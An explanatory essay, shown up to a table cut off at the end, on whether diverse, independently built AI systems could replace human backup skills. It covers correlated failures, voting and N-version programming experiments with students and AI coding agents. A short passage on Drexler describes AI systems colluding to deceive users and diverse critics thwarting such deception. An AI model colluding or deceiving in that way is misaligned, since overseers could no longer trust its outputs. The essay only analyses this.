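# Can diverse, independently built AI systems replace human backup skills?

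## What is being proposed, and what must a backup be able to do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that people recently did themselves, such as writing software, scoring loan applications and reading medical scans. People who stop doing a task tend to lose the skill for it. The loss matters little while the AI system works, but every system fails sometimes, and then a backup has to do the work or catch the error. Usually this has been a human backup, meaning people who have kept enough skill to do the job unaided.

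One proposal is to replace human backup skills with several AI systems that can do the same task and were built independently by different teams. If one system failed, another could take over, so society would not need to keep people able to do the task. The proposal concerns skill rather than authority, so someone who accepts it can still want people to decide what the systems are for and to answer for the results. But people would no longer get the regular practice that keeps them able to do the work without a machine.

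### A hospital with two options

Suppose a hospital uses model A to read its scans and rents it from a provider (a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it). As a backup, the hospital can rent model B, which a different provider built, or employ radiologists who read enough scans on their own to keep their skills.

Real hospitals are close to this choice. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospital system, told a panel in March 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Vara, a Berlin company, had won European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them.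 Neither case includes a model B, though. Katz would have radiologists double-check every abnormal scan. Vara says its monitoring system returns a clinic to full radiologist reading whenever certain warning signals go outside set limits, so the most autonomous product in the field still relies on radiologists as its backup.

In reliability engineering terms, model A, model B and the radiologists are each a channel, and a hospital has redundancy if more than one channel can do the same task. Diversity is any difference, planned or accidental, in how the channels were made or how they work. A joint failure happens when two or more channels fail on the same scan or at the same time. A common cause is a single fault, event or dependency that makes several channels fail, such as a data centre that both providers rent.

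The proposal uses "independent" in two senses. One is that separate teams build their models without communicating. The other is failure independence, which means that A's failure leaves B's chance of failing unchanged. The proposal offers separate teams, but the hospital needs failure independence, which engineers have found hard to obtain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a study of AI systems that write, protect and test software, treats independence as a measurable property of a pair. The same checker may be independent of one builder and share the blind spots of another. So the hospital cannot tell from B's overall accuracy whether B is a good backup for A. It needs the conditional failure probability, which is how often B fails on the scans where A has failed.

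### Why anyone would want this

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models the trade-off a firm faces in maintaining a human backup over two periods. The firm decides how much work to give a worker whose unaided output falls short of the AI system's. Giving the worker more work means less output now but more skill later. If workers cannot change employer, that later skill is valuable to the firm only as a fallback for when the AI system fails, which happens with probability π. If workers can leave, a rival may hire the worker away after the firm has invested in their skill, although the chance to learn can also attract good staff, so mobility does not always reduce the investment. The proposal is to add AI systems until π is so small that firms no longer need to give up output to maintain the worker's skill.

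Human backups would need regular practice without AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates, using a mathematical model of people who delegate to AI, that doing 20% of tasks without it preserves most human capability. Nobody has measured this in a hospital, so the figure is at best a rough guide. Radiologists would have to read one scan in five unaided, year after year, to prepare for an emergency that may never happen. If model A reads scans better than they do, patients in that fifth might get the worse reading. The hospital could avoid this by having radiologists commit to a judgement before they see A's, a method that Singh and colleagues mention, but it would still have to pay for the radiologists' time.

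A second AI system looks easy to provide by comparison. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who are critical of the proposal, concede in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied directly, whereas replicating an AI system takes only computing power. I would give this advantage less weight than it first seems to deserve.

Exact copies of model A save the most, but they make the same mistakes as the original. Someone must therefore pay to build model B separately, even if its provider can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

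People are also slower than automated systems. Ghanem notes that when an automated system repairs a software flaw in seconds, a human approval step holds up the process, so organisations remove it. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems that had to work without human involvement found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities. The average cost was about $152 per task, which no standby team of human experts could match.

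People may also be worse at the task than AI. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the same panel as Katz that his network's AI was "actually better than human beings" at finding breast cancer, and that for women not at high risk a negative result was wrong about 3 times in 10,000. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the "better than human beings" remark to Katz.) That error rate is less impressive than it sounds, because few women at a screening clinic have cancer and even a mediocre reader would be right about most negatives. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. But if Lubarsky is right, or becomes right, care would get worse when a hospital fell back on radiologists, and using model B as the backup might avoid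 that.

A less obvious advantage is that the hospital can test model B whenever it likes by running it on old scans with known outcomes. Human readiness is harder for outsiders to judge, and even a mediocre model B is better than a human backup that exists only in the staffing plan. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), an economic analysis of firms that promise to preserve human skill, finds that more liability insurance for AI does not help buyers tell real competence from empty promises unless insurers inspect how people actually work with the system.

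### Who argues for it, and who fears it

No prominent author appears to defend the full claim. Several defend something near it.

K. Eric Drexler comes closest to giving the idea a theory. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that people could get trustworthy answers from a set of AI systems without trusting any one of them, provided that the systems differ in their histories, knowledge and objectives and have few ways to communicate with each other. Some systems propose answers and others criticise them, and a single honest critic can thwart a deception. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, extends the scheme to large projects, in which competing AI systems draft plans, carry them out and monitor progress, while people still choose the plans with AI advice. Drexler is also addressing a different problem from the hospital's. He wants to prevent collusion, where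 systems cooperate to deceive their users, but two scan readers can miss the same tumour without cooperating, and cutting communication between them would not prevent that.

Writers on AI pluralism, the view that many different AI systems are better than one dominant system, have different aims. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) predicts that deep scientific breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* favours a civilisation of many intelligences over a single all-powerful one. Neither position implies that people can stop practising any skill.

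Ghanem addresses the question most directly. He concedes that the need for independent checks does not by itself establish a need for human ones, and that different AI models, conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can provide independent checks for the faults they cover. But he reserves for people the roles of deciding what the system should do, answering for it, and stopping it as a last resort. These roles do not require a person to approve each action, but they do require competence, which he wants human reviewers to maintain through unaided practice. He therefore stops well short of proposing that AI systems replace human backup skills.

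A larger group, by contrast, fears the loss of skill. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the danger "enfeeblement". According to Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Russell feared that people would lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), added that weakened people and institutions might mismanage the hazardous technologies they had inherited. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that enfeeblement can result from countless small delegations that each make sense, without anyone choosing it. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, extends the worry from technical skills to critical thinking and social care.

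Model B could address some of these concerns. If A fails, a working B would keep scans from going unread. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought, and a reliable AI backup would take away one more reason to need either. On their view, the better the backup works, the more damage it does. Rousse worries that people will lose the capacity to care about what they do, and a better backup would not address that or settle whether people should want to live this way.

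Even on the narrower question, the two kinds of backup affect each other. Singh and colleagues find that a firm may involve its workers most when AI is moderately reliable, because workers have nothing to stay ready for if the system never fails. If B covers A's failures smoothly, the radiologists no longer get practice from those failures, and the hospital loses its reason to arrange other practice. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of skill can start even earlier, because firms and students stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. Radiology is a mixed example so far. According to Semafor, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, but their number in the United States then grew.

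*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested switchover procedures as measures that together make interrupting an AI system less disruptive. The proposal removes human expertise from that list. Whether the hospital can safely do without it depends on what goes wrong and what the backup then has to do.

### Three kinds of failure

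An AI system may be unavailable because the provider has an outage or the network goes down, and unread scans then pile up. This is a nuisance, and dangerous in an emergency department, but at least everybody knows about it.

An AI system may be wrong. For example, suppose Model A classifies a scan as normal when the scan shows a tumour. Its report looks like every other report that day.

The AI system may also become unusable because an attacker tampers with the model or its data, a regulator suspends its licence, or the provider stops selling it. Tampering can be as hard to notice as an ordinary error. A withdrawal is public but may be permanent, and one with no end date calls for very different reserves than a three-hour outage.

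### Four jobs for a backup

A backup must first notice that A has failed. An outage is easy to notice, but a wrong answer is the hardest failure to detect because it triggers no alert, so B would have to read every scan alongside A. B has an advantage over radiologists here because their time costs far more. Vara's monitoring system instead tracks equipment, system health and daily performance at each clinic. This tracking can reveal that the software has begun to drift, but it is less suited to catching one missed tumour on an otherwise normal day.

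A backup needs capacity as well as skill. A handful of expert radiologists could check difficult cases but could not read a whole region's mammograms. B could, if the hospital had already connected it and tested it on the scanners there. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, recommends such a multi-model arrangement in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, but warns that, as far as he knows, login credentials and unfinished conversations do not carry over between models. Human backups face a different obstacle, the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Newcomers who learn the job with AI may never acquire the skill.

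If channel A reports a tumour on a scan and channel B does not, the disagreement serves as an alarm, but somebody or something still has to decide which answer is right. The hospital could buy a third model and take a majority vote. It could treat every alarm as a possible cancer and accept more needless follow-up, or it could ask a radiologist, who then needs enough skill to overrule the two machines. If A and B both miss the tumour, no alarm is raised because their answers agree.

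Restoring the service means getting A back or permanently replacing it, and knowing that the system is fit to use. After an ordinary outage, a few checks may be enough. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia told ITPro that after tampering, restoring the latest saved copy may bring the tampering back, so the organisation has to prove that it is running the right and safe version. To prove this, the hospital needs scans whose correct answers it knows from biopsies or years of follow-up, and people who can judge whether those scans still resemble those of its current patients. Agreement with B is weak evidence that the system is safe if the same attack could have reached both.

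If A never comes back, the hospital can't count on returning to its old way of working. *AI Debris* (2026), on what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that removing a system does not bring back the human capacity it displaced. The skilled staff have left, and much of what they knew was never written down. A hospital that chose B can keep using it, but B will have no backup until the hospital finds a model C or spends years training new radiologists.

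## How much does a second system add when failures are correlated?

If models A and B each misread 6 scans in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the chance that both misread the same scan is the product of the two rates, or 36 in a million. Otherwise, the hospital has to add the covariance of the errors, which can be far larger than that product.

### The chance that both fail

Some scans are harder than others, so model A's chance of failing (a) and model B's (b) vary from scan to scan. If separate teams built the models, it is reasonable to assume that A's failure on a given scan doesn't change B's chance of failing on it, so both fail with probability a × b. The joint failure rate is the average of a × b over all the hospital's scans.

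To find that average, split a into A's overall failure rate plus a deviation for the particular scan, and split b in the same way. The deviations average out to zero, so after multiplying out only two terms remain:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is the average product of A's and B's deviations. It is positive if scans that are unusually hard for A tend to be unusually hard for B, and negative if A's hard scans tend to be easy for B. Ghanem uses the same formula for an AI system that writes code and another that checks it, where a flaw escapes if the writer makes it and the checker misses it.

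Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why the covariance is usually positive. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to the same specification. An input's difficulty is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn separately have the same chance of failing on a given input, so a and b are equal and the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty. That variance is positive unless every input is equally hard.

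In their illustration, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The coins don't affect each other, but they share the condition, as two programs share an input. The gap can remain even when failures are rare, because it depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on the average difficulty.

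### The hospital in numbers

Suppose 99% of the hospital's scans are easy and each model misreads 0.1% of them. The other 1% are hard, and each model misreads half. Each model then fails on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6% of all scans. Both fail on 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, about 70 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this ratio the dependency factor.

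Only 1% of all scans are hard, but 83% of the scans that A misreads are hard. B misreads half of those hard scans, so it fails on about 42% of the scans that A misreads. A hospital that knew only B's overall accuracy would expect B to read 99.4% of A's failures correctly, but B reads only 58% of them correctly. Adding a third model that also misreads half the hard scans would halve the joint failures, to 0.125% of all scans.

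These figures are invented, but they are not unusually pessimistic. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example in which one program fails on 0.58% of inputs and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. If the programs failed independently, both would fail on only 0.003%.

Suppose a radiologist replaces B and misreads 5% of scans, about eight times B's error rate. If the radiologist is equally likely to misread every scan, hard or easy, the covariance is zero, and the radiologist misreads only 5% of the scans that A misreads. A and the radiologist then both fail on 0.03% of scans, about an eighth of the rate for A and B. The radiologist would be a better backup than B at any error rate below 42%.

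That conclusion depends heavily on the colleague misreading hard and easy scans at the same rate. If the colleague instead misread half of the hard scans, as the models do, and 4.5% of the easy ones, the overall error rate would still be 5%. But the colleague would misread 42.5% of the scans that A misreads, making them a slightly worse backup than B.

| Backup for model A | Backup's own error rate | Failures on scans that A misreads | Scans per 100,000 that every channel misreads |
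|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 599 |
| Model B, if independent of A | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4 |
| Model B | 0.6% | 41.8% | 250 |
| Models B and C | 0.6% each | 20.9% (both fail) | 125 |
| Radiologist, hard and easy scans alike | 5% | 5% | 30 |
| Radiologist who finds the same scans hard | 5% | 42.5% | 255 |

So two radiologists with the same overall record can differ more than eightfold in their value as backups. Real radiologists presumably fall between these two. A radiologist who looks at A's reading before forming a view becomes more likely to repeat A's errors, and Ghanem notes that this person is no longer an independent check.

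The example also assumes that A and B fail independently within the hard 1%. A particular pair might miss the same half of those scans, which would double the joint failure rate to about 0.5%, or opposite halves, which would bring it close to zero. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to the average over all the pairs that teams might have built. For a pair that already exists, Littlewood and colleagues suggest dividing the cases into classes, multiplying the two systems' failure rates within each class, and averaging the products, weighted by how common each class is. A hospital could do this by scanner type or breast density. This estimate is best read as a lower limit on joint failures, since scans within a class still vary in difficulty.

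### When channels find different cases hard

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for one method can be easy for another, so a and b can differ and the covariance can be negative. Suppose A misreads every scan in one half of the hard group and none in the other half, while B does the reverse. Each model still fails on 0.6% of scans, but both fail together on about one scan in a million, which is less often than if their failures were independent.

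Some real programs have had negatively correlated failures. Bishop describes a study of reactor-protection software in which some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. The equivalent in radiology would be one model that errs only by missing tumours and another only by raising false alarms.

Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system. They defend the weaker claim that, among channels of equal reliability, different methods give fewer joint failures on average than one method does. But if B is very different from A and much less reliable, the pair may fail more often than two models built by A's method. Conversely, a pair of mediocre but different channels can beat a pair of excellent but similar ones. Model A and the first radiologist are a partial example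 of this, since one channel is excellent and the other mediocre.

### A floor that more channels cannot lower

When scans differ only in difficulty, each extra model still helps a little, but a common cause can make extra channels useless. Reliability engineers often represent this with the beta-factor model, which *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) applied to oil and gas installations. The model splits a channel's failure rate, λ, into (1 − β)λ for failures of that channel alone and βλ for failures with a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, states the key assumption that when the common cause occurs, every channel in the group fails.

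All the channels therefore fail together at a rate of at least βλ, however many there are, so redundancy can reduce failures by at most a factor of 1/β. If 10% of A's failures had a shared cause, a second model would cut the rate of total failure from 0.6% to 0.063%. A third would bring it to 0.060%, where it would stay even with a hundred models.

Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and estimated β at 11–20%, depending on the equipment. The industry's data handbook had given 5–7%. Redundancy could have cut failures by a factor of 14 to 20 under the handbook's figures, but only by 5 to 9 under the new ones. The percentages do not carry over to AI, because the equipment was valves, detectors and sensors. But even engineers who knew this equipment well had assumed less than half the shared failures that the records suggest. For a given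 type of equipment, some installations had no common-cause failures and others had many, so an industry average is a poor guide to any one site.

The beta-factor model suits outages. If A and B run in the same data centre, an outage that stops them will also stop a third AI model there. Eckhardt and Lee's model suits wrong readings better, because C may correctly read a scan that A and B both misread. But no image-reading model can detect a tumour that leaves no trace on the image, so such tumours also set a minimum failure rate.

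Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent opinions n correlated ones are worth. The usual answer is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the error correlation, the degree to which two channels err on the same cases beyond what their separate error rates predict. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, but if every pair has correlation r, the variance falls only by the factor shown. In the hospital example r is about 0.41. Two models are then worth 1.4 independent ones, ten are worth 2.1, and no number of models is worth more than 1/r, or 2.4.

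This assumes that the channels are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and that their answers are averaged, as a hospital might average risk scores. It does not give the chance that all of them fail. Treating A and B as 1.4 independent models and raising 0.6% to the power of 1.4 gives joint failures on 0.07% of scans, less than a third of the true rate.

### Choosing between channels that disagree

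The joint failure rates above count a scan as saved if at least one channel reads it correctly. This assumes that something always picks the right answer, which Littlewood and colleagues call perfect adjudication. In a hospital, somebody has to arrange how the answer is picked, and the three common arrangements differ greatly in how well they work.

One way to use a second system is to switch to it when the first fails. Software engineers build "recovery blocks", in which one program runs at a time and another takes over if its output fails a test. This works well for an outage, but it corrects wrong readings only when the test catches them. If the test catches half of A's errors, even a perfect backup leaves 0.3% of scans misread.

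Cross-checking flags the scans on which the two models disagree. In the example, A and B disagree on about 700 scans in 100,000, and both are wrong on another 250 that go unflagged. Each model is right on about half of the 700, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is right on a given scan. If the hospital chose between them by coin toss, it would get 350 of these scans wrong. Together with the 250 unflagged errors, that makes 600 misread scans, the same number as with A alone. Adding B identifies scans to recheck, but it has not yet reduced the number of errors.

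The radiologist who reads hard and easy scans equally well also needs a judge to settle disagreements with A. The two would disagree on about 5,500 scans in 100,000, and A would be right on nine in ten of them. A judge who always sided with A would make the radiologist useless, and one who always sided with the radiologist would raise the number of errors from A's 600 to 5,000.

The same radiologist does much better as the judge between A and B. Reading only the 700 scans on which A and B disagree, the radiologist would get about 35 wrong, for a total of 285 misread scans instead of 600. If the radiologist finds the same scans hard as the models do, the total is about 510. In both cases, the hospital still needs the human skill that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

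A third model can act as the judge, which amounts to a majority vote. In the hospital example, the majority is wrong on 0.50% of scans, compared with 0.60% for A alone. Voting removes nearly all the errors on easy scans but does not reduce errors on hard ones, because when each model is wrong half the time, the majority is too, however many models vote.

Voting can also increase failures. If each model misread 60% of the hard scans, one model would fail on 0.70% of all scans, three voting models on 0.65% and seven on 0.71%. A very large panel would approach 1%, since the majority would be wrong on every hard scan. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern, with failures falling and then rising as programs were added. Even in a more favourable hypothetical case, where the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, a vote needed 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion, compared with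 five if failures were independent.

A majority vote among diverse models can be wrong more often than a vote among copies of one model. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of hard scan, and each of three models fails on a different two kinds. Two of the three models then fail on any given hard scan, so the majority is wrong on all of them, while three copies of one model would be wrong on only two-thirds. Littlewood and colleagues mention that such cases exist.

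Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer is also a form of voting. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a synthesis of other people's experiments, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps with reasoning slips, which vary from one attempt to the next. It does not help when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then goes wrong in the same way.

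A hospital can sometimes use a fixed rule instead of a judge. In a reactor protection system with two channels, either channel alone can order a shutdown. This works only if the task can stop without harm. Bishop compares such a pair with three programs that vote. If each program has a 90% chance of containing no faults, and faults arise independently, the pair is safe 99% of the time and the trio 97%. The trio does worse because two faulty programs are enough to defeat either arrangement, and a trio contains three possible pairs. For scans, the rule would be to recall the patient whenever either channel reports a tumour. This would reduce missed tumours, but with the first radiologist as the second channel, it would also recall about 5,000 healthy patients in every 100,000.

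A system with four models can also work without a judge. The models run in two pairs, and if the two models in one pair disagree, the system uses the other pair's answer. On the hard scans, though, the second pair would also disagree half the time.

### How much testing can show

The hospital could run A and B on old scans with known outcomes and count the joint failures. If the true joint failure rate is q, the chance of seeing none in n scans is about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq reaches 3. So a test with no joint failures in n scans shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, warned software engineers about the consequences of this kind of limit.

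If 1,000 scans produce no joint failure, the hospital can conclude that the joint failure rate is below 0.3%, but this doesn't rule out the 0.25% rate of the pair in the example. The hospital would need about 84,000 scans without a joint failure to show that A and B do as well as independence predicts, and 3 million to show a rate below one in a million. Such tests are possible for modest targets. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and below one in 10,000 about 46,000. They report that the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was tested this way. A backup might need fewer trials if it were simple enough for engineers to argue that it has no faults, but no system that reads mammograms is that simple.

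Testing B only on scans that A is known to have misread saves the hospital some of B's computing time, but it doesn't reduce the work of establishing the right answers. If B read 300 of these scans without error, its probability of failing when A fails would be below 1%, and the joint failure rate would be below 0.006%. But A misreads so few scans that finding 300 failures takes about 50,000 scans with known outcomes. Testing both systems on all 50,000 and finding no joint failures would give the same bound directly.

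The result also holds only for scans like those in the test and for the versions of A and B that were tested. As a precaution, Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the trials since then. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year would need ten months to collect 84,000, and then years of follow-up to learn which readings were right. By then, the providers may well have replaced both models.

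## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Long before AI systems could write programs, software engineers tested whether programs written by separate teams fail independently. They studied N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. In this method, N teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer.

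Avizienis conjectured that teams working separately would seldom make errors that coincide. If he was right, each version could be less reliable and need less testing, because voting among the versions would remove most errors. Some advocates suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. Researchers did not test the conjecture in the early experiments. Some assumed it was true, and others found shared errors but had too little data to estimate how common they were.

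### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran the first experiment designed to test whether independently written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The program checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and produces 241 yes-or-no results. The specification prescribed no algorithms, and an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

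Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, which they equated to about 20 years of operation. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used the programs' separate failure rates to calculate the chance that two or more would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. *Reliability via N-version programming*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, puts the expected number of these joint failures at about 127 in the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255,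 which is about 100 standard deviations higher. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs. One Irvine program failed on all of those inputs, although it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, while another Irvine program failed on none of them. On these tests, the first would have been a useless backup for the Virginia program and the second a perfect one, but a buyer could not have told which was which from how the students worked. Separating the teams by 3,000 miles did not help either, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson identified in their first analysis involved programs from both universities.

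The average backup did much better than the worst one. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another picked at random also failed 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times the average program's failure rate of 0.07%, so the programs clearly did not fail independently. Still, the average backup was right on about 98% of the inputs where the first program failed.

### Shared faults and joint failures

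Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

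Programs that share a fault can still rarely fail together. The cosine fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. Programs can also fail together without sharing a fault. Many joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code, and Knight and Leveson concluded that these programs failed together because of what they were computing for those inputs. A buyer who inspected two programs and found no common mistake could therefore still have a poor backup.

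They offered two explanations for the overlap. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, and the students did name surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, testing may catch the mistakes that only one person makes but miss the misconceptions that many people share. Even the student with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults in common with others.

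### The critics

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly objected that the students had not really done N-version programming. They said the experiment imposed no development standards, tested the programs too little and used too small a problem, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the procedure Avizienis himself had published. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose.

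The critics also said that their own results were different. In a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles, teams wrote six programs in six languages, and the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair. But the study counted identical faults and did not report how often the programs failed on the same inputs. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which in Knight and Leveson's view left the programs little room to differ. Testing after acceptance found five faults, and two were again an identical pair. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that testing removes the unusual faults first.

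Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed even when three versions gave three different wrong answers. In that case no majority exists, and the system can raise an alarm instead of acting on an error. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has failed too, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. Joseph's objection has some merit for tasks that can stop without harm, but it doesn't apply when the answer is yes or no, because two wrong versions then always agree.

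The strongest reply came from a second experiment, in which a group led by NASA had 20 programs written at four universities. The process was close to the one the critics recommended, and Kelly himself took part. According to Knight and Leveson, this group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics may still be right that a better process reduces joint failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it.

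### Whether voting still pays

Knight and Leveson claimed that calculations assuming independence would overestimate the reliability of N-version programming, but they never claimed that the method was useless. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that it could still be worth the money. He thought three versions of ordinary quality with a majority vote would be more reliable than one excellent version that cost as much as all three, even though the three versions' failures were correlated.

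Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and an average trio on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, an average trio would have failed on about one input in a million, given the programs' separate failure rates. The real trios failed more than 30 times as often.

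Hatton also expected the benefit of voting to grow as the versions became more reliable. When Littlewood and his colleagues removed the worst programs from the data one by one, the improvement from voting first dropped to 7-fold and then rose unevenly, reaching 92-fold at one point. The NASA programs showed the opposite pattern. Where they were most reliable, voting only halved the failures, whereas in harsher conditions it cut them 64-fold. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and his colleagues concluded that nobody can predict which pattern a new project will follow.

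The cost of writing several versions also matters. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports an analysis by Lui Sha of whether a team with a fixed budget should build one reliable program or three whose outputs are put to a vote. Sha almost always favoured the single program. That was a good reason to leave the method to a few safety-critical industries when each version took a team of people months to write. An AI agent can now write a version for very little money, so the cost argument is much weaker.

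### AI agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They asked each of 23 models from five developers to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others delivered no usable program or crashed.

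The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. This ratio of 3.7, compared with ten for the students, understates how related the failures were, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and so raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the Pascal programs, about 3 joint failures were expected and 419 occurred.

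Nearly all the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Three of the 15 conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake was concentrated in two of them. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The circumcircle is too big when the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees; otherwise the two circles are the same. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

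Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is true of a smaller group of failures, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle in a way that the wording allowed but the reference program did not. It is less convincing for the circle errors, because the specification asks plainly whether the points can be contained in a circle, and the agents got the mathematics wrong. Rewriting the specification would remove the ambiguity about angles but would not correct the agents' misconception about geometry.

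Changing the agent or the language reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written by the same agent and 55% of pairs written by different agents.

### Why the worst trios failed 419 times

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. Single programs failed 387 times on average and trios 131 times, and 68% of the trios never failed. But the worst trios failed 419 times.

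The published totals are consistent with 18 of the programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In a trio with only one of these programs, the other two outvote it every time. A trio with two or three of them fails on all 419 inputs, however good any remaining member is. There are 5,406 such trios, 31% of the total, and almost all the others have no failures.

Much of the fall in the mean is also due to the one very poor program. It accounts for over half of all single-program failures, and any two sound programs outvote it. Without that program, voting would have reduced the mean only from about 173 failures to 123.

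More versions would have helped in this case, because only 18 of the 48 programs had the mistake and a vote among all 48 would have been right. Using a single program written by OpenAI's Codex agent would have been simpler, since none of the 11 ever failed. But a buyer could not have known this from the acceptance tests, because all 48 programs had passed them.

### Students and agents compared

| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
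|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 22% | 56% |
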